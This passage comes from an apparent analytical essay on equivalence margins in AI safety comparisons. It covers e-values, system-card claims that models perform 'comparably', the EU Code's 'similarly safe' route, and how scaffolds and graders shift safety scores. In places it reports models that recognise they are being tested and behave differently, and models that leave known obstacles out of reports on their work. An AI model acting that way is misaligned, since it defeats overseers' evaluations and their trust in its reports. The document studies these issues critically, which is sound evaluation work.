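E[ Pr(θ ≥ Δ̂ | chosen α) / α ] ≤ 1.

This is the average ratio from Koning's example, and it now can't exceed 1. The loss bound still holds in the same averaged form, so a decision maker can compare 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000 extra harmful answers, with levels of 20%, 5% and 1% respectively, before deciding.

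The guarantee covers only the average over all the levels the developer might have chosen, so it doesn't ensure that reports labelled 99% are wrong only 1% of the time. If the developer still used that label only when the bound fell below the true difference, those reports would all be wrong, but there would be few enough of them to keep the average down. Koning considered requiring the right error rate at each level separately, but found that no useful method could meet this requirement. An analyst couldn't even report a result at a more cautious level than necessary.

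The flexibility also raises the 5% bound from 1.8 to 2.5 points, and the developer would need about 2,600 prompts per model, with the same failure rates, to bring it back to 1.8. In Koning's simple comparison of two bell curves, an ordinary 5% test requires a likelihood ratio of about 3.14, while a test that allows for a later choice of level requires 20. Other e-values would give somewhat different bounds, but *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) shows for several kinds of later choice that the rules nobody can improve on must be based on e-values. Hemerik and Koning mention Bayesian analysis as an alternative. It needs no level, but the analyst has to state beforehand how likely different values are, which often involves a subjective judgement.

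A developer who commits to the 5% level in advance can keep the ordinary bound of 1.8 points. Koobs and Koning treat this as a special curve that gives 1.8 points at every level of 5% or more and no bound at stricter levels. For most safety comparisons, committing to one level seems better, because the level is much easier to agree on than the margin and few readers need to choose it for themselves.

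### Multiplying the evidence

E-values have a second advantage, which may matter more in practice. Multiplying the e-values from two independent studies gives another valid e-value. In betting terms, the developer stakes the whole payout from the first study on the second.

Suppose the developer repeats the comparison with 1,000 new prompts per model and gets the same failure rates. Each study has an e-value of 4.9 against a difference of 2 percentage points or more, short of the 20 needed at the 5% level. The product of the two e-values is 24, so the developer can now rule out such a difference.

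The same calculation works directly on the curves. At a level of about 22%, each study has a bound of just under 2 points. Since 22% of 22% is about 5%, the combined bound at the 5% level is also just under 2 points. If the studies had different curves, the analyst would try every pair of levels whose product is 5%, take the larger of the two bounds for each pair, and keep the smallest result.

The studies have to measure the same difference, and the developer has to include all of them. Leaving out a batch because it went badly would invalidate the guarantee. But Koobs and Koning show that with suitable e-values, an analyst can check the running product after each batch and decide whether to collect another, which an ordinary test does not allow without adjustments.

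When two analyses share the same data, as when two graders score the same answers, the developer can't multiply the e-values but can average them, using weights chosen beforehand. If the graders' e-values against a 2-point difference were 4.9 and 1.5, the average with equal weights would be 3.2.

### Do the critics and the authors disagree?

The previous section gave the two main objections to data-dependent margins. Campbell and Gustafson object that the models are certain to pass because of how the margin is set, and Ng objects that a repeat study confirms the result only about half the time. Ng considered the approach unacceptable for a trial meant to confirm a claim.

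Koobs and Koning accept both facts but consider them irrelevant. They think the objections turn the bound back into a hypothesis and concern the error rate of a test that nobody needs to run. They would rather compare statistical methods by the guarantees these give decision-makers, and by that standard the bound does better than a verdict at one margin.

They are right about the bound. Ng's coin flip shows that bounds vary from study to study, as any estimate does. Two studies of the same design can each have a 95% chance of producing a bound above the true difference, even though the second bound is lower than the first only half the time. With e-values, the second study doesn't need to produce a lower bound, because its evidence adds to the first study's.

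The critics are right about the word "equivalent". Someone who computes a bound of 1.8 points and then calls the models equivalent has made a claim that no result could have contradicted. Koobs and Koning's guarantee doesn't cover that claim, and they don't say it does.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Koobs and Koning quote Campbell and Gustafson as concluding that a data-dependent margin "lacks the formalism of equivalence testing". But Campbell and Gustafson use the phrase to describe their own fallback, which is simply to report a confidence interval, and a one-sided bound is one end of such an interval.

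The disagreement is about policy. Koobs and Koning don't object to fixed-margin tests in themselves, but they want regulators to stop requiring them unless the loss actually depends on one value. The European Medicines Agency's 2025 draft keeps the fixed margin. In a plain-language article for *ERCIM News*, Koobs and Koning add that if no natural margin exists, no expert or convention can create one.

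That is true, but experts can set a margin without claiming that they found it in nature. Speed limits are useful even though there is no natural speed at which driving becomes dangerous. A margin fixed in advance also commits the people who set it. Koobs and Koning's decision maker wants to keep losses low and only needs good information. A developer with a finished model and a launch date may not be like that, and with only a bound, such a developer can decide afterwards that 1.8 points is fine, or that 3 points would have been.

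The bound does not show whether 1.8 points is acceptable. A difference that large would mean the new model fails 60% more often than the old one's observed rate of 3.0%. People who would accept 5,000 extra harmful answers a year should object to a full release that might add 18,000, while people who would accept 20,000 could agree to it. They can all accept the statistics and still disagree about the release because they differ in how much harm they would allow.

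## What do safety reports and rules mean by a comparable model?

When a large AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what risks it found. Many claims in these reports are comparisons. Because it is very hard to show that a model is safe in absolute terms, developers often say that it is about as safe as a model people already use. They rarely define "about as safe". OpenAI gave an exact definition in August 2026, but under that definition, models count as similar when testing fails to find a difference between them.

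### "Comparably" at OpenAI

On 6 August, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The system card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), defines performing "comparably" as showing "no statistically significant difference". The reference model is the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which ChatGPT users had before the update.

OpenAI tested the models on difficult conversations drawn from real use, without the filters used in the product. The score is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies. The table shows Sol's scores and the corresponding failure rates.

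| Category | Reference model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Failure rate | OpenAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.967 | 0.959 | 3.3% → 4.1% | Comparable |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.987 | 0.997 | 1.3% → 0.3% | Comparable |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | 5.7% → 9.4% | Comparable |
| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 | 3.5% → 1.8% | Comparable |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 | 6.3% → 6.6% | Comparable |
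| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 17.3% → 23.5% | Exception |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 3.0% → 8.6% | Exception |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.939 | 0.922 | 6.1% → 7.8% | Comparable |

OpenAI calls the two models comparable, even though the failure rate for extremism rose by two-thirds. Readers would need to know how many prompts OpenAI used to judge whether that description is reasonable, but the safety tables give neither sample sizes nor confidence intervals.

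The scores give a clue to how many prompts were in each set. OpenAI's table has extremism scores for six models, including Luna and three older models, and all six scores match passing 48, 49 or 50 of 53 prompts. The hate scores are similarly consistent with a set of 57 prompts. If there were 53 extremism prompts, the reference model failed on three and Sol failed on five.

Two extra failures are weak evidence that Sol is worse. But if the answers are treated as separate samples, the 90% interval for the change in the failure rate runs from about −4.6 to +12.2 percentage points, so OpenAI could claim equivalence only with a margin above about 12.2 points. A standard difference test would not have been significant unless Sol had failed on about ten of the 53 prompts, more than three times as many as the reference model. The test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a deterioration only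 if Sol's true failure rate had been about 25%.

### A different hidden margin in every row

OpenAI also published tests of how its models treat users under 18 for the first time. The score rose from 0.635 to 0.808 on conversations about eating disorders, nearly halving the failure rate, and from 0.725 to 0.865 on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. OpenAI describes gains in some of these categories, but reports in the next sentence that it observed no statistically significant differences.

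On a simple two-sample test, a rise as large as the one for eating disorders could be non-significant only if there were about 50 prompts or fewer. OpenAI may have used a stricter test, such as one that corrects for the number of categories, but it doesn't name the test. Whichever test it used, if a 17-point improvement was not significant, a 17-point deterioration probably wouldn't have been either, and OpenAI would have had to call that comparable too.

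A fall of 6.2 points on gore made Sol an exception, while a change of 17 points in another table counted as comparable. As with the p > 0.10 rule for the seven toxicology laboratories, a smaller test lets a larger difference pass, and nobody chose the size of the test based on how harmful the content is. A harm that OpenAI tests with few prompts therefore gets the widest margin, even if it is one of the worst.

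The exceptions also show that the definition doesn't specify direction. OpenAI writes that Luna performs comparably in every category except gore, but Luna's gore score rose from 0.827 to 0.865. On extremist images, Luna's failure rate rose from 1.8% to 7.0%, which OpenAI reports as a minor regression with "low statistical significance". A reader can't tell from that phrase whether the result passed the usual significance test or just missed it.

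A statistically significant regression does not by itself stop OpenAI from releasing a model. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, the share of Sol's messages that broke the rules rose significantly, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had not seen an increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Real traffic may well be better evidence than a simulation, but "we did not observe an increase", like "no significant difference", doesn't rule out a meaningful increase unless OpenAI also says how large an increase it would have noticed.

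Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI sets numerical limits and explains them. It gives the number of items in most of its tests of dangerous capabilities and compares the scores with thresholds. A virology test has 350 questions and a threshold of 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The threshold for predicting which proteins will bind to each other is 30%, based on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of OpenAI's own specialists. Readers can dispute these thresholds because OpenAI states them and explains where they came from, but it gives no margin for extremism that they could dispute in the same way.

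### A reference model that moves

Comparing a new model with the one it replaces makes sense, because that is the change users will experience. The trouble comes when developers do it repeatedly. OpenAI's scores for sexual content involving minors show how this can happen:

| Version | Score | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.829 | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.991 | 0.9% |
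| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.939 | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.922 | 7.8% |

Sol counts as comparable because its failure rate is only 1.7 points above the June version's. But that rate is about seven points above the May version's, and more than eight times as high. Sol is still much better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant, so OpenAI's models are not simply getting worse. However, a developer that always compares a model with its latest predecessor can call every step comparable while the total change becomes large. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this biocreep. A fixed margin doesn't prevent it, since three steps of 2 points add up to 6. The developer also needs to compare each model with a fixed reference.

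The comparison is harder still because OpenAI built these evaluations around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. This is a good way to find problems, but it can make a later model look safer by comparison than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 5% of all prompts, but on different ones. A test made mostly of the old model's failures would make the new one look far safer. If the two models only tied on that test, the new one might well be worse overall. The size of this effect here depends on which models OpenAI used to pick the prompts, and the June version may not have been among them.

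### When similarity replaces a test

A developer can also use a claim of similarity to justify skipping tests. OpenAI tracks whether its models could speed up AI research enough to become dangerous, a category it calls AI self-improvement. It did not run its tests for this category on the August models. OpenAI says this is because Sol has similar capabilities to the July version on several intelligence evaluations, and the July version was below the threshold for high capability. It doesn't name these evaluations or say how close the scores were.

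Skipping the tests is probably sensible for a minor update, since testing two nearly identical models reveals little. But the claim of similarity then has to replace the missing test, so it needs a margin even more than the safety scores do. That margin would specify how large a gain on the intelligence evaluations would have made OpenAI run the tests. The right size depends partly on how far below the threshold the July version was. If it was far below, a moderate gain wouldn't matter, but if it was just below, even a small one might.

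### Anthropic's chain of comparisons

Anthropic's wording is looser. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic called Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 in tests of its behavior. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos 5 performed "broadly comparably" to Opus 4.8 and another earlier model, Mythos Preview, in resisting malicious attacks while carrying out tasks. For example, Mythos 5 scored between those two models on safety tests for coding and computer use.

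A rule that a new model must score between two earlier models can at least be checked. It resembles the method European regulators use for modified crops, where the variation among accepted varieties sets the limits. It shares that method's weakness, because the further apart the two earlier models score, the more a new model can differ from the better one. The rule also helps only if people had good reason to accept the worse model.

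Anthropic inferred that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because Fable 5 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. (Alignment is the degree to which a model acts as its developers intend, for example by not deceiving users.) The inference is based on how the company is known to have made the two products, which is a much better basis than similar scores.

In July, Fable 5 became the reference for another model. In the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company reasons roughly as follows:

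1. Fable 5 poses very low alignment risk.
2. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5.
3. Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties.
4. So the alignment risk from Opus 5 is also very low.

The argument is rightly one-sided, since nobody would object if Opus 5 were safer. The second step needs a limit on how much more capable Opus 5 could be, at least on the skills that matter for causing harm. A model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at one of these skills. The third step depends on how hard Anthropic looked, because a shorter investigation would also find nothing new. The summary gives no margin for either step.

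The first step became doubtful within weeks. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic rated alignment risk as low instead of very low. It said it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. That explanation doesn't show that Opus 5 is worse than Fable 5. But any mistake in the reference model's risk rating carries over to a model judged "no worse", so if the reference model is riskier than people thought, the other model may be too.

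### The autumn 2026 models

The newest reports use similar language. Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) includes the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. According to these highlights, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed similarly to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The highlights don't give a number for "similarly".

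Mowshowitz doesn't find the similarity reassuring. GPT-6 Astra already seemed badly misaligned to him, so matching it is a low standard. He also expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, in which case equal scores would hide a decline. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor.

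Anthropic has measured something similar in Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November with Fable 5.2. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and an AI judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior.

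This matters more for a comparison than for a single score. Suppose two models misbehave equally often in a test, but the newer one more often realizes that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Outside the test, the newer model would be worse. No margin on the test score would reveal this, because the test would have lost some of its ability to detect a difference, which drug regulators call assay sensitivity. A model might instead misbehave more when it thinks that nothing is real, so even the direction of the error is uncertain.

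*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the Fable 5.2 card. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment remains low, and agrees that the model doesn't cross the company's second threshold for biological weapons. But he objects to Anthropic's decision that the model doesn't trigger another threshold, Autonomy Threat Model 2. Only days earlier, the evaluation group METR had estimated that AI research and development inside Anthropic was being accelerated by a factor of about 1.9. He also criticizes how Anthropic makes such decisions. The company collects a lot of data, sees that the new model is somewhat more capable than the last, and then decides whether it has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this mostly produces good decisions, but he wants to know what higher number would have triggered the biological threshold. If nobody names that number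 beforehand, each of a series of modest improvements can look too small to matter.

### Claims about compressed models

Nobody seems to have counted how often safety reports state a margin. The closest evidence is the audit of compressed language models from the first section, in which Singh found no margin stated in advance. The audit covers compression, mostly tested on ordinary benchmarks, so it is only indirect evidence about safety reports. But phrases in it, such as "negligible degradation", are much like those in system cards.

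Singh registered the audit's rules in advance and drew 17 claims from three kinds of source: papers that introduce compression methods, official descriptions of compressed models, and documentation from companies that make software for running them. One claim was ineligible. None of the other 16 came with the model's results on each test item for the tasks it covered. Three sources released such results only for other tasks, and five reported too little for Singh to assess the claim numerically.

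The missing item-by-item results matter because an average score hides changes that cancel out. Discordance, or churn, is the share of test items on which two models get different results. Singh calculated it for 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original, with models from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. The median discordance was about five times the median difference in average score. In 145 comparisons the average scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different items right.

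Singh compressed the same model with two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and gave both versions 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their scores differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the problems were solved only by the GPTQ version and 8.5% only by the AWQ version. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to compress the model. In five of eight such comparisons, changing that sample reversed which method scored higher.

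The same thing can happen with safety scores, where it may do more harm. If OpenAI's older model failed on three extremism prompts and Sol failed on five, Sol's failures might include all three of the old ones or none of them. If they include none, there are five new ways to get harmful help, and people who had blocked the old three, for example with a filter, would have no protection against the new ones. Readers can't distinguish between these cases from OpenAI's table because it gives only averages.

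### Reasons that AI researchers give for a margin

The few AI papers that state a margin often give weak reasons for it. *PRISM*, one of the examples in the first section, labels its 7-point margin as post hoc. Readers can therefore discount the result, but they still have no reason to think that a 7-point difference is negligible.

Some researchers defend a margin by comparing it with a much larger gap. If two groups of models differ by 30 points, for example, a 5-point margin looks small. This is better than giving no reason, and it resembles the drug regulators' method of preserving a share of a known effect. It shows that a 5-point loss is too small to move a model from one group to the other, but not that users would be unaffected by it. Choosing a larger gap for the comparison also makes a larger margin seem reasonable.

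Singh classifies 11 of the audited claims with a uniform margin of 2 points but treats this as a planning figure. The person making the claim should declare the margin, since they should know what the model is for. A 2-point loss on school mathematics is more tolerable than a 2-point rise in help with weapons.

### "Similarly safe or safer" under the EU Code

In Europe, a claim that two models are alike can have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that could pose a systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Appendix 2 of its safety and security chapter lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly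 safe or safer" than a safe reference model if three conditions hold:

1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could come about with the new model.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model's scores are all lower than the reference model's or equal to them, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. The developer knows of no differences between the models, for example in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

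Lower scores are better here because these benchmarks measure potentially dangerous abilities. The developer judges each systemic risk separately, so a model can count as similarly safe for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. This is partial similarity, in the terms used for the toxicology laboratories. Within one risk, the word "all" works like the intersection-union rule, since failing on a single benchmark is enough to rule out the claim.

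For the risk in question, the status frees the developer from having independent outside evaluators test the model before release and from giving such evaluators free access to it afterwards. If the status covers every systemic risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates it would otherwise have to send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer still has to assess the risks itself. But it also judges the similarity itself, and the status removes the requirement to involve the outside evaluators, who are best placed to notice a mistake in that judgement.

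### Measurement error and acceptable difference

Only the second condition is quantitative, and it doesn't specify any numbers. A "margin of error" normally means how far a score might be from the model's true ability because the benchmark has a limited number of questions, so it shrinks as the developer adds more. An equivalence margin is a real difference that people have agreed to tolerate, and it stays the same however many questions there are. In the Code, "negligible" could mean either one.

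Definitions of a comparable model need some allowance for measurement error. If a developer compared a model with an exact copy of itself on five benchmarks and required that the copy score no higher on any of them, random variation would make the copy fail about 31 times in 32.

But if any difference within the margin of error counts as equal, the condition becomes the same as OpenAI's definition of "comparably" and is easier to meet with small benchmarks. On a benchmark with 350 questions, the size of OpenAI's virology test, a new model could score up to about 47% without differing significantly from a reference model that scores 40%. If the new model's true score were 3 points higher than the reference model's on each of five such benchmarks, it would pass all five about half the time.

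The Code guards against this by requiring developers to allow for uncertainty, including measurement error and a lack of information about the reference model, by adding a "sufficiently wide safety margin". This shifts the burden of proof to developers, because uncertainty now counts against them. On a strict reading, the whole plausible range for the new model's ability would have to lie at or below the reference model's. In the example, the new model would need to score about 34% or less.

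| Reading of the second condition | Highest score that passes, if the reference model scores 40% on 350 questions |
|---|---|
| No allowance for error | 40% |
| Any difference within the margin of error counts as equal | about 47% |
| The safety margin must cover the measurement error | about 34% |

A model exactly as capable as the reference would pass the strict version only 5% of the time on one benchmark, and practically never on five. That can't be the intended result, since the rule is meant for similarly safe models as well as safer ones. To make the strict version workable, someone has to say how large a real increase in capability would be acceptable. The Code comes close to this when it lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in the systemic risk. This rightly ties the tolerated difference to its consequences, but each developer still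 has to turn "minor" and "material" into numbers.

The three terms can be used together if the developer first decides what increase would be immaterial, for example 5 points on the virology test, and explains why. It then measures the difference and adds the uncertainty as the safety margin. The new model passes if the total is below 5 points. This is a non-inferiority test, which the Code's wording allows but doesn't require.

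A low benchmark score is also weak evidence if models of different skill get similar scores. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.06% on its internal set of hacking challenges and had saturated the test. A much more skilled model could score at most 3 points higher, so the two might look equal. With a benchmark like that, the developer would have to rely on the other two conditions.

Both conditions depend on the developer not foreseeing or not knowing of a relevant difference, so a developer that investigates less can meet them more easily. The Code limits this somewhat by using a standard of reasonable foresight. Still, the result is closer to a difference test than to an equivalence test, because models count as similar unless someone finds a relevant difference.

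### Which models may serve as the reference

A developer can use a model as its safe reference only if the model was on the market before the Commission published the safety chapter in July 2025, or has gone through the full risk assessment under the Code, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about how the model works, a condition the Code treats as met for the developer's own models, and must have no reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risk is unacceptable.

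The first route is generous, since a model could qualify without going through the Code's assessment. It was practical because otherwise no developer would have had a reference model when the Code began. Those older models were much less capable than today's, so by late 2026 few new frontier models could score as low on dangerous abilities. The second route matters more now. If a model that qualified by comparison can later become the reference for another, small tolerated increases could add up, as the increases in OpenAI's scores did between May and August.

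Under the Code, if a reference model turns out to be unsafe and loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or take on the duties it had been excused from. During that time, the newer model can stay on the market without the outside evaluation that was waived because it was similar to the reference model. Anthropic's move from rating alignment risk "very low" to rating it "low" shows why such a rule is needed, although that change would not necessarily make a model's risk unacceptable.

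## When do two evaluation runs measure the same thing?

Every claim in the previous section, from OpenAI's "comparably" to the EU Code's "similarly safe or safer", compares scores from at least two evaluation runs. An evaluation run is one execution of a test set on one version of a model, with particular settings, tools and grading. If two runs differ in anything besides the model, part of the gap between their scores may come from that other difference, and an equivalence test can't separate that part from the part due to the model. Toxicologists have the same problem when laboratories run the same assay with different bacterial stocks, as happened with laboratory 7 in the Ames study.

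### What has to stay the same

A developer comparing two models should give both the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) and the same prompts, word for word. Both models need the same tools and the same scaffold, the software around a model that lets it take several steps, use tools or check its own work. The length limit, the number of attempts, the grader and the sampling settings, which control how random the answers are, should also match.

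The number of attempts allowed per task is easy to overlook, but it can change whether two models pass as equivalent. Suppose one model succeeds at a hacking task 10% of the time and another 20%. With one attempt per task, their scores are 10 points apart. With ten independent attempts, where one success is enough, they score about 65% and 89%, a gap of 24 points. With 50 attempts, both score above 99%, and the gap is half a point. If the margin is 5 points, the same two models could pass as equivalent only in the 50-attempt run.

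The claim also determines what a developer has to hold constant. If the claim is about the model, both runs should use the same scaffold. If it is about a product, the scaffold is part of what users get, so the developer should compare the new model in its new scaffold with the old model in its old one. If the new product scores worse, the developer won't know from this comparison whether the model or the scaffold caused the drop.

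OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports scores for older models using their latest versions, so these scores may differ slightly from those published at launch. Rerunning the reference model is right because both models are then evaluated on the same test. A score copied from an older system card may come from a different test or a different version of the reference model.

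Some published comparisons don't use the same questions for both models. On a public leaderboard, Singh found cases where the runs for a model and its compressed version had no test items in common. Singh therefore counted an item only if the full prompt text was identical in both runs, which a computer can check in seconds.

### One model in four scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much safety scores change when the model stays the same and the scaffold changes. The study appeared in March, and a revision in October corrected some of the numbers. Gringras gave 2,617 test cases to six models: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model was meant to answer every case in four set-ups:

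- Direct: the model answers in a single call, with no scaffold.
- ReAct: the model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a text search or a scratchpad. It used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs.
- Multi-agent: a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer, and the first copy may then revise it.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

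The cases come from four benchmarks. BBQ tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. The sycophancy benchmark tests whether a model agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses. XSTest/OR-Bench mixes 125 unsafe requests, which a model should refuse, with 375 harmless ones that an overcautious model might refuse. The first three benchmarks are multiple-choice, so software reads off the chosen letter, while an AI judge grades the fourth.

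Gringras kept the cases and model versions the same across the set-ups, and set the randomness to zero for every model except GPT-5.2, which doesn't allow it. Each scaffold needs its own internal prompts, so the study measures the scaffold and its prompts together. Despite these controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 2,000 sycophancy prompts intended for Gemini 3 Pro. The March version counted those answers. The revision drops them, along with about 700 other records, and analyzes the remaining 60,112.

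Gringras registered an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points before collecting the data, giving as the reason that this is the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. That is the right kind of reason, but an example of such a decision would strengthen it. Gringras adds that the margin is smaller than the spread between models on any of the benchmarks. On BBQ, however, the six models are only 6.6 points apart, so the margin is almost a third of the spread. Gringras also points out that the significance of a 2-point drop depends on how safe the model was to begin with. Such a drop doubles the failures of a model that is safe 98% of the time, but adds only a fifteenth to those of a model that is safe 70% of the time.

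Pooled over all models and benchmarks, the share of safe answers was 0.8 percentage points lower with ReAct than with direct calls. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but its 90% interval runs from about −1.2 to −0.3, so ReAct is also equivalent to direct calls within 2 points. With about 15,000 runs per set-up, the study was large enough to show both. The significance is less stable than the equivalence in one respect, because it disappears when Gringras leaves out Claude Opus 4.6.

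The multi-agent scaffold also lowered the pooled score by 0.8 points and passed. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer per 14 cases.

The results for single benchmarks are much less reassuring. The table gives the change from direct calls in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3), equivalent | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
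| Sycophancy | +0.3 (−1.1 to +1.7), equivalent | +2.1 (+0.9 to +3.3) | +0.2 (−1.5 to +2.1) |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 (−0.1 to +1.3), equivalent | +4.1 (+3.2 to +5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to +0.3), equivalent | +6.7 (+5.0 to +8.4) |

Only four of the twelve comparisons are equivalent within 2 points. Six of the other eight have intervals wholly outside the margin, so more data would not make them equivalent. No scaffold meets the margin on all four benchmarks, so none supports a claim of global similarity.

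The multi-agent scaffold passed overall because its large loss on BBQ and its gain on TruthfulQA mostly cancelled out. On BBQ, the share of correct choices fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, but rose slightly when it did not. The critic may have made the models answer "unknown" too often.

Gringras also planned to check margins of 1, 3 and 5 points. Judging by the intervals in the table, 1 of the 12 comparisons passes at 1 point, 5 pass at 3 points and 6 pass at 5 points. ReAct's pooled result fails at 1 point, and map-reduce's fails at all three margins.

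If only a loss of safety matters, 8 of the 12 comparisons pass a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin. But a developer should check which behaviors a score combines before accepting it. In one of the eight, map-reduce improved the score on XSTest/OR-Bench, partly because models refused fewer harmless requests (GPT-5.2 wrongly refused 37% of them instead of 57%). Llama 4 also refused fewer of the unsafe requests, 83% instead of 94%.

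Averages over models can mislead in the same way. On sycophancy, map-reduce hardly changed the pooled score, but it made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8.

### A scaffold that changed the question

Much of the loss under map-reduce may have come from a change in the test. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, the copies working on the parts almost never received the answer options. Only the copy that combined the results had the original question. Gringras gave the options to the copies working on the parts in 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA cases for five of the models. This recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4.

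Whether this makes the original result wrong depends on the claim. A company that runs its product this way will get the worse answers, whatever the cause, but the result is much less informative about whether scaffolds weaken a model's safety training.

Gringras also gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored 57% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42% when the models chose from options, but GPT-5.2 fell behind, 60% to 75%, when they wrote their own answers. An AI judge scored the open-ended answers, so the grader changed along with the format, and the experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the reversal.

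Changes in grading can affect a comparison. In the March version of the study, models scored 16.2 points higher on BBQ with open-ended questions than with multiple choice. In the October revision, the gap is 4.8 points. The open-ended scores are the same in both versions, but every model's multiple-choice score rose by 10 to 12 points, presumably because Gringras scored the same answers differently.

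### The same answers, a different score

Before software can grade a mathematics answer, it has to find the final number in the model's text. When Singh changed the rule for finding that number, one small model's score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its output was identical. This result is exploratory and comes from one model and one test, but the change in score is larger than any effect of compression in Singh's study. Singh also tried five changes to the test configuration, and each altered which questions the model got right by 0.8 to 1.6 times as much as compressing the model did.

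Scoring two models by the same rule doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Most models in Gringras's study gave a short answer, but Llama 4 tended to discuss several options before giving its answer. When the software took the last valid answer in the text instead of the first, Llama 4's accuracy in one BBQ test rose from 76.7% to 93.0%, while the other models' scores hardly changed. Taking the first valid answer would have made Llama 4 look much more biased than it was.

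In another test, Gringras's software searched for a capital letter and sometimes found the pronoun "I", as in "I can determine that". This mistake caused most of a 48-point gap between two commercial agent frameworks. Gringras found it only when he read the models' answers next to their scores, and fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points.

AI judges avoid some of these mistakes but make others. In the scaffolding study, the same judge scored 10,870 answers a second time and changed its verdict on 1.7% of them. Such changes mostly cancel out if they go equally in both directions, but they could use up most of a 2-point margin if they favor one model.

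### Differences between builds

The models themselves can vary by chance. For example, GPTQ and AWQ compress a model using a sample of text (the calibration sample), and the result can depend on the sample. Singh compressed four models five times with each method, using a new sample from the same collection of web pages each time. Both methods used the same sample in each repetition, so neither could benefit from better text. Singh then compared the methods for each model on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test, making eight comparisons.

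The five reversals in the previous section come from these comparisons. In 7 of the 8 comparisons, at least one method's score varied across samples by as much as the average gap between the two methods. Three of the five reversals were on the mathematics test, where 1,000 problems are too few to resolve most of the gaps, so noise could explain those three. The averages over five samples were usually more stable.

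Testing one build is enough for a claim about one released model, because users get exactly that build. But a claim that a new training method is as safe as the old one covers models that don't exist yet, so one build from each method is weak evidence for it, just as one batch of bacteria would be for a new laboratory method.

### Why a blunt test favors equivalence

The errors described so far could make two similar models look different or two different models look similar. A loss of assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference if one exists, has only the second effect. The European Medicines Agency explains that it makes two treatments look more alike than they are. A sloppy trial may therefore help a company trying to prove that its drug is equivalent to another, though not one trying to prove that its drug is better.

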